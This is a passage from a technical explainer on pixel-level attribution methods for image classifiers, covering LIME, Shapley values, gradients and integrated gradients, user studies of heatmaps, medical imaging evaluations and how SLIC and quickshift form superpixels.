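Both detectors are extreme cases, and LIME does better on others. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if more than half of its p parts are visible. Part j then affects the output when exactly half of the other parts are visible, which is fairly common. Each coefficient is about 0.18 with 21 parts and about 0.018 with 2,001. LIME does better still on a linear model. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that it then gives each part the sum of wᵤ(xᵤ − rᵤ) over its pixels, where wᵤ is the model's weight for pixel u. For the linear cat classifier with four pixels, replacing pixels with black gives coefficients of 11.2, −115.5, 2.4 and 4.0, which are exactly the terms of the model's sum. But a real photograph has 50,176 pixels, and if they contributed equally to a raw score of 7, each would get 0.00014.

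So the severe shrinkage isn't inevitable. But even in favourable cases, a pixel's true coefficient is small, and LIME must estimate it from a limited number of samples.

### Estimating 50,176 coefficients from 1,000 samples

Each sample gives the regression one equation. With 1,000 samples and 50,176 pixels, there are far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the scores equally well. The penalty on large coefficients, rather than the model's behavior, determines which of these sets the software returns.

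A given sample has about a one in a million chance of showing all 20 parts that the first detector needs. With 1,000 samples per run, no sample would trigger the detector in 999 runs out of 1,000, and every coefficient would be exactly zero. The detector that needs more than half of 2,001 pixels responds in about half the samples, which is much more informative. But even if we estimate a pixel's coefficient directly, as the average score with the pixel on minus the average with it off, 1,000 samples leave a typical error of about 0.03. That is larger than the true value of 0.018, so we couldn't tell a pixel that matters from one that doesn't. Averaging the estimates over the whole ear would reveal the effect, but that amounts to using the ear as the feature.

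Shapley values have the same difficulty. Suppose a detector needs all 2,000 pixels of an ear, and we estimate the pixels' Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Each order gives all its credit to the ear pixel that comes last, so about 61% of the ear pixels would get exactly zero by chance. Adding pixels one by one would also require about 50 million evaluations of the model. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, is LIME with sample weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, and it therefore has the same shortage of equations. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, found that there were too many pixel subsets for an accurate approximation, and used a version that blocks out groups of pixels instead.

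Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients are close to their limit with high probability if the number of samples n is above a threshold that grows as d⁷. Doubling the number of parts multiplies this threshold by 128, and going from 60 superpixels to 50,176 pixels multiplies it by about 3 × 10²⁰. The threshold is only an upper bound on the number of samples needed, so fewer may be enough. It is also extremely loose. With the constants from the paper's appendix and the default bandwidth, it is more than 10⁴⁶ samples for just 60 superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui doubt that their method of proof can give a much better rate.

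*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) derives a lower bound on the number of samples an explanation needs. It treats the explanation as a message that the model's scores have to convey. Each score carries a limited amount of information, so a long message needs many scores. If every part may have its own coefficient, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to d. If only k parts matter and the task is to find out which, it must grow roughly as k log(d/k).

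Identifying the same region takes far more information with pixels than with superpixels. There are about 5.5 million ways to choose 5 superpixels out of 60, so identifying the right five takes 22 bits. Those five superpixels cover about 4,200 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and identifying that many pixels individually takes nearly 21,000 bits, or 21 bits from each of 1,000 samples. In Karakaya and Ercetin's model, a score can carry 21 bits only if the signal is more than a trillion times stronger than the noise.

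This count includes every possible scattering of 4,200 pixels, while real objects are connected patches. A method that assumed connected patches would need far fewer bits, and superpixels add this assumption.

Karakaya and Ercetin also tested the idea on a photograph of an astronaut, using an artificial model that adds random noise to the total brightness of the face. With 800 samples, an explanation using about 60 superpixels located the face, but one using about 10,000 pixels did not. With 300 samples, the explanation matched the truth well when the image had far fewer than 150 parts, got worse as the number of parts approached 300, and then became useless. The model was linear apart from the noise, so it should have been easy for LIME to explain. Explanations of real networks have further errors because no linear surrogate fits those networks exactly.

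### What to put in place of a pixel

More samples would not help if the replacement step leaves the image unchanged. By default, LIME replaces each part with its own mean colour. The mean colour of a single pixel is the colour of that pixel, so rᵤ = xᵤ and the altered image has the value

zⱼxᵤ + (1 − zⱼ)xᵤ = xᵤ

whatever the coin tosses were. All 1,000 altered images are copies of the original, the model gives them all the same score, and every coefficient is zero. This happens for any model and any photograph. Small patches come close to the same failure. As Sokol and Flach point out, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the smaller a patch is, the less its mean colour hides.

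Pixel-sized parts therefore need another replacement value, and the usual options all have faults. Black is simple, but a pixel that is already black doesn't change. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a linear model that has large weights in one corner of a digit image. The corner is black, so its coefficient is zero. Gevaert and colleagues compare three other choices. The average colour of the dataset has the same weakness as black for pixels near that average. Random colours destroy more information but create harsh speckles that photographs don't contain. Blurring looks more natural but may leave information the model can still use. The choice of colour also changes which superpixels LIME highlights.

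Unnatural images are a problem because the model never learned how to classify them. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) gives the example of a freight car that a classifier recognised with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car, and to 0.003 when grey patches covered the background and left the car visible. The classifier was probably responding to the strange grey shapes, but the scores alone can't rule out that the background matters more than the car.

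To fix this, they filled the gap with a generative model, a network trained to complete images with plausible content. If we hide the car, the model fills in more of the scene behind it. To test how well this removes an object, they took 1,000 photographs of birds, filled in each bird's outline in several ways, and checked how often another classifier still named the right species.

| What fills the bird's outline | Still classified correctly |
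|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| A blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring an object or filling it with grey leaves a silhouette, which may explain why the classifier did better with these methods. Random noise removed more than the generative model did, but it doesn't look like a photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen built the generative model into LIME and two other methods. On three standard tests, the resulting heatmaps were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, and they varied less when the settings changed.

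The remedy has limits. The generative model had learned to fill in backgrounds, so when it had to invent a background around a bird, it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. The explanation also depends on two networks instead of one, so if the heatmap looks wrong, either could be the cause.

Realistic replacement doesn't help much for single pixels. The most plausible colour for one missing pixel is close to that of its neighbours, which is usually close to its original colour. A good generative model would therefore put back nearly the same pixel, removing little information and leaving the altered image almost identical to the original.

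### Gradients

Gradient methods avoid the sampling and replacement problems because they don't remove any pixels. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly and all other pixels stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network computes it for all 150,528 colour values, which takes about as much computation as evaluating the model a few times.

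The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a classifier turns a raw score s into a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = 0 the probability is 0.5 and its slope is 0.25. At s = 10 the probability is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005. As the classifier becomes more confident, the gradient for every pixel shrinks, even though the pixels produced that confidence. Researchers call this saturation.

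Pixel gradients are also noisy. Gevaert and colleagues explain that they can change rapidly with small changes to the image. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave like one linear model for some images and like another, with different gradients, for slightly different images.

Training may add to the noise. A model might have a weight of 5 on one pixel and −5 on its neighbour. In most photographs the two pixels have nearly the same brightness, so their contributions nearly cancel. The weights therefore do little harm to the predictions, and training does little to remove them. But the heatmap would show one pixel as strong evidence for the class and the next as strong evidence against it. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, reduces the noise in the heatmap by averaging the gradients from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

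Integrated gradients deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline image, such as a black one, and gradually fades in the photograph. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

attribution of pixel u = (xᵤ − rᵤ) × average gradient at u between baseline and photograph

In practice, 20 steps are often enough. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's. If the raw score in the example above rises from 0 to 10 during the fade, the attributions add up to about 0.5, even though the gradient at the end is almost zero. But the method needs a baseline, so it has the same problem with replacement values. For example, a black pixel gets no attribution if the baseline is black.

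The detectors with p parts show how these methods relate to LIME. Suppose each part's visibility varies from 0 (replaced) to 1 (fully visible), and the score is the product of the p visibilities. This score is a smooth version of the detector that needs every part. Its gradient with respect to one part's visibility is the product of the other p − 1 visibilities, which is t^(p−1) when every part has visibility t.

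- At the photograph itself, t = 1 and the gradient is 1, the same as the result of removing one part.
- Averaged over the whole fade from 0 to 1, it is 1/p, the same as the Shapley value.
- Halfway through the fade, t = 1/2 and it is 1/2^(p−1), the same as LIME's coefficient.

For a smooth version of the detector that needs only one part, no matter which, the same three calculations give 0, 1/p and 1/2^(p−1), which again match the results of the other methods. In these examples, LIME reflects the model's behavior halfway between the photograph and the replacement image, and integrated gradients reflect its behavior along the whole path between them.

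Garreau and Mardaoui found a similar connection in real networks. The sum of the integrated gradients of the pixels in each superpixel approximates LIME's coefficient for that superpixel, and for linear models the two are equal. They compared the top five superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per network, dividing the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one. Random choice would score about 0.05. A very simple network scored 0.99, a 12-layer one scored 0.71, and three large networks trained on ordinary photographs scored between 0.35 and 0.43, or roughly three shared superpixels out of five. The connection disappears for models without useful gradients, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees and have a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

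Integrated gradients thus give each pixel a score without LIME's sampling problem. The scores are still small when many pixels contribute to the output, and it is also unclear what anyone can conclude from them.

### What attributions cannot tell us

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, when an attribution method is complete and linear, it is unsafe to conclude from a positive attribution that increasing the feature would increase the score, or from a zero that the feature doesn't matter. People often draw both conclusions. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's score minus the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

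Suppose a model's only feature is the brightness of a pixel, currently 0.5, with black (0) as the baseline. Model A scores 0 at black, falls to −0.1 at a brightness of 0.4, then rises to 0 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 0.6. Model B's score is always the negative of model A's. Both models score 0 at the baseline and at the current brightness, so every complete method must give the pixel an attribution of 0 in both. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises model A's score and lowers model B's, so we can't tell from the attribution which model we have.

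The general theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct answers when one description is true and when the other is. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and tossing a coin does equally well.

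The result rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over a range around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but a set containing only linear models does not, and these attributions are reliable for linear models.

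The theorem is about guarantees, so it covers the worst case and doesn't show that the networks people train are as awkward as models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this gap by studying a family of simple curves, for which the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient can reliably detect whether the score is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

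They also ran experiments on real data, with ten networks for each dataset. The two tasks were to determine whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to the feature at all. Features could change by up to 10% of their range. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance, while Shapley values and integrated gradients mostly did not. On three sets of small images, with single pixels as features, every method was close to chance.

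This is the most direct evidence against using single-pixel attributions, though it is weaker evidence against LIME than it appears. The version of LIME tested added random noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels, and fitted its coefficients to 100 samples. Even the smallest images had 784 pixels, so it again had too few equations to determine the coefficients.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest choosing a precise question and testing the model directly. For example, a hospital may want to know whether an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark covering ten pixels. By their calculation, about 20,000 evaluations would detect a response with over 90% probability and no false alarms, provided that the classifier's score can't change too abruptly. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Someone must also identify the watermark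 as a feature before the test can be run.

The order of importance of correlated features can also change when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and order all the features without ties. If two features carry the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and another on the second, so a faithful ranking has to reverse their order. Averaging over many models gives a stable result, but it ranks the two features equally. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, and most of the evidence comes from tabular data, so the result applies to heatmaps only by analogy. But neighbouring pixels are very strongly correlated, so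 their order of importance is probably unstable too.

Pixel heatmaps can still contain information. Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight sets of images, comparing each heatmap with one made of random numbers. In one test, they replaced the pixels with the highest attributions first and measured how quickly the score fell. On images of 28 by 28 pixels, most methods beat the random heatmap on nearly all the tests. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, the results depended more on the test. In another test, they removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the fall in the score matched the sum of the pixels' attributions. On large images, this test gave much steadier results when they removed whole segments instead of scattered pixels. Pixel attributions can thus be informative when we add them up over a region, which is roughly what people do by eye when they look at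 a heatmap.

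## What people learn from pixel heatmaps

A heatmap shows only a location. Even when a viewer can name the highlighted region, the heatmap doesn't show which properties of that region the classifier responds to.

### Where and what

Suppose a heatmap for the class "dog" has a bright patch on the dog's ear. The classifier might be responding to the ear's pointed shape, the texture of its fur or its brown colour. Imagine three classifiers, each responding to one of these properties, that all give the photograph a score of 0.9. If we cover the ear with grey, the shape, texture and colour all disappear, and all three scores fall to 0.3. A method that removes parts of the image therefore gives the ear an importance of 0.6 in all three cases. To tell the classifiers apart, we would have to change one property and keep the others. For example, recolouring the ear black would lower only the score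 of the classifier that responds to colour.

A very detailed heatmap may give a hint about whether a classifier relies on shape, since one that does might have larger gradients along the ear's outline. But the hint is weak, because colour and texture also change at the outline and pixel gradients are noisy.

Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, give the example of a heatmap that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as evidence for the class "young adult". The heatmap does not show whether the classifier used the whiteness of the teeth or the smile. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) calls this a fundamental problem with heatmaps, and computes attributions at a hidden layer instead of the pixels. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) sorts heatmaps by the question they are used to answer, and warns that users may misinterpret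 them.

### Captions on photographs of cabs

People may also misjudge the location a heatmap highlights. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, a method for measuring how much a named concept matters to a class. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a picture of a cab. They trained four networks on these images, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each network. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out what each network relied on. All four could still recognise cabs, so the team concluded that the picture mattered more than the caption for that class.

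Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks. One had been trained only with correct captions, and the other only with random words. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and the two heatmap methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their heatmaps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were and how confident they were in their answers.

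The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time. With 300 judgements, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so this result is indistinguishable from the 50% that guessing would give. The workers were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one method's heatmaps led people to the right answer, the other method's did not, so people's conclusions depended on which method had produced the heatmaps.

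The right answers in this experiment are not entirely certain. A network that can classify photographs accurately without captions might still use a caption when there is one, so people who thought the caption mattered more to the first network may have been partly right. This doubt hardly applies to the second network, since random words could not help it to recognise a cab. People still saw no clear difference in how much the caption and the picture mattered to that network.

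### Judging whether a classifier is right

Heatmaps might still help with practical tasks, such as deciding when to trust a classifier. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants. For each photograph, participants saw the classifier's label and confidence score and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with that label. About half of the participants judged everyday images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

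The team tested two methods for explaining the classifier. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which produces smooth, coarse blobs. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small region that best preserves the class score. A third heatmap came from a separate network that highlights the most eye-catching object in any photograph, without using the classifier. The team also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values in a pilot study but dropped them because their heatmaps were too noisy to be useful.

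| What people saw besides the photograph, label and confidence score | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures come from images chosen to be hard. The classifier got two-thirds of them wrong, and half of its errors came from adversarial perturbations. Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues considered only natural images and weighted them by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts the classifier's label when its confidence is high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the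 time.

Heatmaps helped people here by up to four percentage points, but the one that didn't use the classifier helped about as much as the other two. The heatmaps probably helped by drawing attention to the main object, which makes the label easier to check, and people probably learned little about the classifier from them.

On natural photographs of dogs, the simple rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse with or without heatmaps. Few of them could tell similar breeds apart, and the heatmaps often marked a large part of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguishes it from similar breeds. The similar photographs raised accuracy to 82.9% here, although they had lowered it on the harder set.

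The team also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% of the labels correctly, and the six who used similar photographs judged 76.7% correctly. The groups were too small to establish much, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes heatmaps more useful.

### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

If a heatmap that ignores the classifier can be as helpful as one that explains it, people need another way to tell the two apart. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A fully scrambled network has lost everything it learned, so an explanation of its output should look different. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled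 labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant that sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap even after the team scrambled every layer. Its heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a classifier.

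In one example, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the team had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pixels marked as counting for and against the class had changed. The outline persists partly because pixels that match the baseline get no attribution. For a white digit on a black background, with a black baseline, only the digit can appear in the heatmap, whatever the weights are.

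Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticized the check because most of the test images contained a single object. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, in which case their correct heatmaps would be similar. They therefore made images that each combined photographs from two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it passed this version of the check.

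*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two further problems. First, a method that outputs pure noise does extremely well, because two noisy heatmaps have nothing in common. The check therefore favours noisy methods such as plain gradients. Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues instead tested methods by blurring parts of the image and measuring the effect on the prediction, Guided Backprop did better than plain gradients.

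Researchers still use the check, often with these objections in mind. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one of several diagnostics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. It may not even be necessary, because a faithful method could fail on images with only one object.

*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the check to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. After scrambling only the final classification layer, the correlation between old and new heatmaps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Scrambling one more block left SmoothGrad's correlation at 0.81, and scrambling deeper reduced it to 0.32 or less. The paper concludes that much of a SmoothGrad heatmap reflects the structure of the image rather than what the classifier learned. Binder and colleagues'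 second objection applies too, because most of the network was intact when the correlation was high.

The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared one method's heatmaps from before and after scrambling. Their cosine similarity was 0.963 out of a maximum of 1, while their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The method appears to clearly fail by the first measure but not by the second. Cosine similarity is nearly always high for smooth heatmaps without negative values. For example, two heatmaps with the values (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though they rank the two patches in opposite orders.

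Similar heatmaps also don't guarantee similar calculations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) traced paths through scrambled and unscrambled networks, and found almost no relation between the similarity of two heatmaps and the similarity of the underlying calculations. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people judge an image to be. The heatmaps were usually stable when they retrained a network of the same design. But one family of networks had mostly learned to track image quality, and they concluded that good predictions did not reveal which cues people use.

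### Predicting what a classifier will do

A more demanding test of a heatmap is whether it helps people predict the classifier's output on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test, with 1,150 participants recruited and about 240 analysed for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images. The new images had no heatmaps, so participants had to learn a rule they could apply without them.

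The first classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to most people. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and foxes, the team chose images that the classifier got wrong half the time, so people could not do well just by recognising the animal. One group saw heatmaps that did not depend on the classifier, in case any heatmap made people pay more attention.

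Averaging the three rounds gives these rates of correct predictions:

| Heatmap shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaf family | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| One that ignores the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
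| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the first two tasks. For huskies and wolves, the improvement was statistically significant for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes. For leaves, it was significant for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Heatmaps that ignored the classifier helped little or not at all, unlike in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where people could succeed by examining the photograph more carefully.

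No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues found that the best predictor of this failure was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. Neither a standard measure of faithfulness nor the visual complexity of the heatmaps explained the result. A person who sees snow highlighted for one class and fur for the other can state a rule. If the ears are highlighted for both kinds of fox, the person also needs to know which property of the ears matters.

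This explanation fits the difference between where and what, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. The team picked the two foxes because the classifier made many mistakes with them, and there may have been no simple rule for people to learn. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, Fel (2024) offers a second hypothesis, that the classifiers use strategies too unlike human ones.

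Recent user studies have often used easier questions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classifier's answer. These ratings measure plausibility, and people can rate a heatmap highly even if they learn nothing from it. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people did a task with a right answer, identifying which object in a photograph a heatmap was meant to explain. This tests whether people can read a location from the heatmap, but not whether they know what the model responded to there.

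### Copyright marks and trojans

A heatmap can reveal the husky classifier's fault just by showing which part of the image the classifier uses. Longo and colleagues describe a better-known example, a classifier that recognises pictures of horses by a copyright mark that many of them carry. A heatmap with a bright patch on the mark and nothing on the horse makes the problem obvious. It doesn't matter whether the classifier uses the mark's shape or its colour, because neither has anything to do with horses. An engineer can confirm that the classifier relies on the mark by erasing it and checking whether the score falls.

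Heatmaps work well for this because the mark is small, separate from the horse and easy to name. They would be much less useful for a fault that affects the whole image, such as the sepia tone, which no list of superpixels could convey.

One benchmark tested heatmaps on networks in which researchers had planted trojans, which are hidden responses such as labeling any picture that contains a certain small sticker "goldfish". Because the researchers knew where each sticker was, they could compare the heatmaps from 16 methods with a correct map, with 1 at each pixel of the sticker and 0 elsewhere. They also scored an edge detector and a blank map of zeros. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat the blank map.

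The blank map is an odd baseline because the score can favor it over a heatmap that clearly shows the sticker. The score was the average difference between a heatmap and the correct map over all pixels. Suppose the sticker covers 500 of the 50,176 pixels. The blank map is wrong by 1 at each of those pixels, for a total error of 500. A heatmap with a value of 1 on the whole sticker and 0.02 everywhere else has a total error of about 994, nearly twice that of the blank map, though anyone looking at it would find the sticker at once. A heatmap that marked only a single pixel of the sticker would beat the blank map.

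The benchmark therefore shows that most heatmaps contain a lot of irrelevant colour, which agrees with the noise in pixel gradients, but not whether people would have found the trojans. The copyright mark is better evidence on that question, but it is a single success, and someone looking through the highest-scoring horse pictures might have noticed it without a heatmap.

### Doctors and medical scans

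Medical imaging is one of the main fields where people might use heatmaps to make serious decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attributions, mostly heatmaps, were included in 37 of the studies. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

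Clinicians usually said they liked the explanations. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. The larger studies that measured decisions were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The improvement from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the explanations prompted were mistakes. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses.

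Ud Din and colleagues found little evidence that heatmaps warn doctors when a model is wrong. They also discuss an experiment with 92 radiologists in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on incorrect advice. They left it out of their main review because people had designed its explanations by hand.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), which combines experiments on people working with AI, is more favourable to explanations. It found that people improved more in studies where the AI gave an explanation. But it covers all kinds of explanation, not just pixel heatmaps, and the studies with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

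The review's closest comparison between heatmaps and concepts comes from three studies of prostate MRI. In the first, 10 radiologists rated several attribution methods poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the highlighted areas were in the wrong places. A companion study, also with 10 radiologists, found that attributions did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven radiologists who used interactive explanations based on medical concepts reported better understanding and more trust, and they scored the scans more accurately.

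Chance can strongly affect results from samples this small. Suppose that 3 of 10 radiologists found heatmaps helpful and 6 of 7 found concepts helpful. The usual 95% intervals for the share among all similar radiologists would run from 7% to 65% for heatmaps and from 42% to nearly 100% for concepts. Having each radiologist read many scans would measure those individuals more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much other radiologists differ from them. The review's rule assigns a high risk of bias to any study with fewer than 10 clinicians, which includes the concept study.

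Including more radiologists would not be enough to show whether the concepts themselves made the difference, because the studies also differed in design and only the concept-based explanations are described as interactive. Heatmaps that marked the right places might have earned better ratings too. Researchers would need to give comparable radiologists both kinds of explanation for the same model and scans.

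## Superpixels as features, and how segmentation changes the explanation

A superpixel is easier to name than a single pixel if its borders follow the outline of something in the picture. But an algorithm draws those borders, usually by colour, before LIME runs the classifier.

### How SLIC and quickshift group pixels

Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2010), in *SLIC Superpixels*, describe each pixel by five numbers. Two give its position, and three give its colour as lightness and places on a green-to-red scale and a blue-to-yellow scale. Their algorithm, SLIC, is a local version of k-means, a standard method for sorting points into k groups around movable centres. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, set out the steps.

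1. SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. With 49 centres on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, S is 32.
2. It moves each centre to the spot in the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge.
3. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, looking only at centres within a window of 2S by 2S pixels.
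4. It moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, then repeats steps 3 and 4 until the centres almost stop moving.
5. It attaches any stray pixels to a neighbouring superpixel.

"Nearest" in step 3 refers to a distance that combines colour and position:

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m controls how compact the patches are. A large m produces neat, squarish patches, and a small m lets the patches follow colour more closely.

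Suppose a brown dog lies on a brown sofa, and SLIC runs with grid spacing S = 32 and compactness m = 10. A pixel on the dog's ear is 20 pixels from a cluster centre on the ear and differs from it in colour by 3. It is 14 pixels from a centre on the sofa and differs from that one by 4. Its SLIC distance is 6.9 to the ear's centre and 5.9 to the sofa's, so SLIC groups it with the sofa. The opposite mistake, splitting one object part into several superpixels, is also common. If the dog has a white blaze on its forehead, SLIC may split the head in two because the blaze differs so much from the brown fur around it.

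LIME's default algorithm is quickshift, which has no preset centres. It first estimates a density for each pixel, which is high if many pixels of similar colour lie nearby. *Exploring and Exploiting Diversity for Image Segmentation* (2017) gives the formula as

f(x) = (c/n) × Σ k(d(x, xₗ))

where the sum runs over all n pixels, d is a distance in colour and position, k is a function that shrinks as the distance grows, and c is a constant. Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density, which joins the whole image into one tree. Finally it cuts every link longer than a set limit, and each piece that remains is a superpixel.

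For example, take three brown pixels in a row with densities 3, 6 and 4, followed by three grey ones with densities 2, 5 and 1. The outer brown pixels link to the middle brown one, and the outer grey pixels link to the middle grey one. The middle grey pixel links to the middle brown one, the only denser pixel, and this link is long because the colours differ. If the limit on link length is low, quickshift cuts this link and produces a brown superpixel and a grey one. If the limit is high, all six pixels form one superpixel. Jiang (2017), in *On the Consistency of Quick Shift*, describes this limit as a way to merge the less prominent clusters. The limit affects the number of superpixels, but users can't set that number directly as they can with SLIC.

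Neither algorithm uses any information about objects. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2012), in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, report that SLIC follows image boundaries at least as well as earlier methods, while *FuSS* (2022) warns that it may neglect an image's natural edges. These claims are compatible because the first only compares SLIC with other algorithms. Colour edges also don't always match object boundaries, so a segmentation that traced them perfectly would still separate a zebra's stripes and merge a polar bear with the snow.

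### Different borders, different questions

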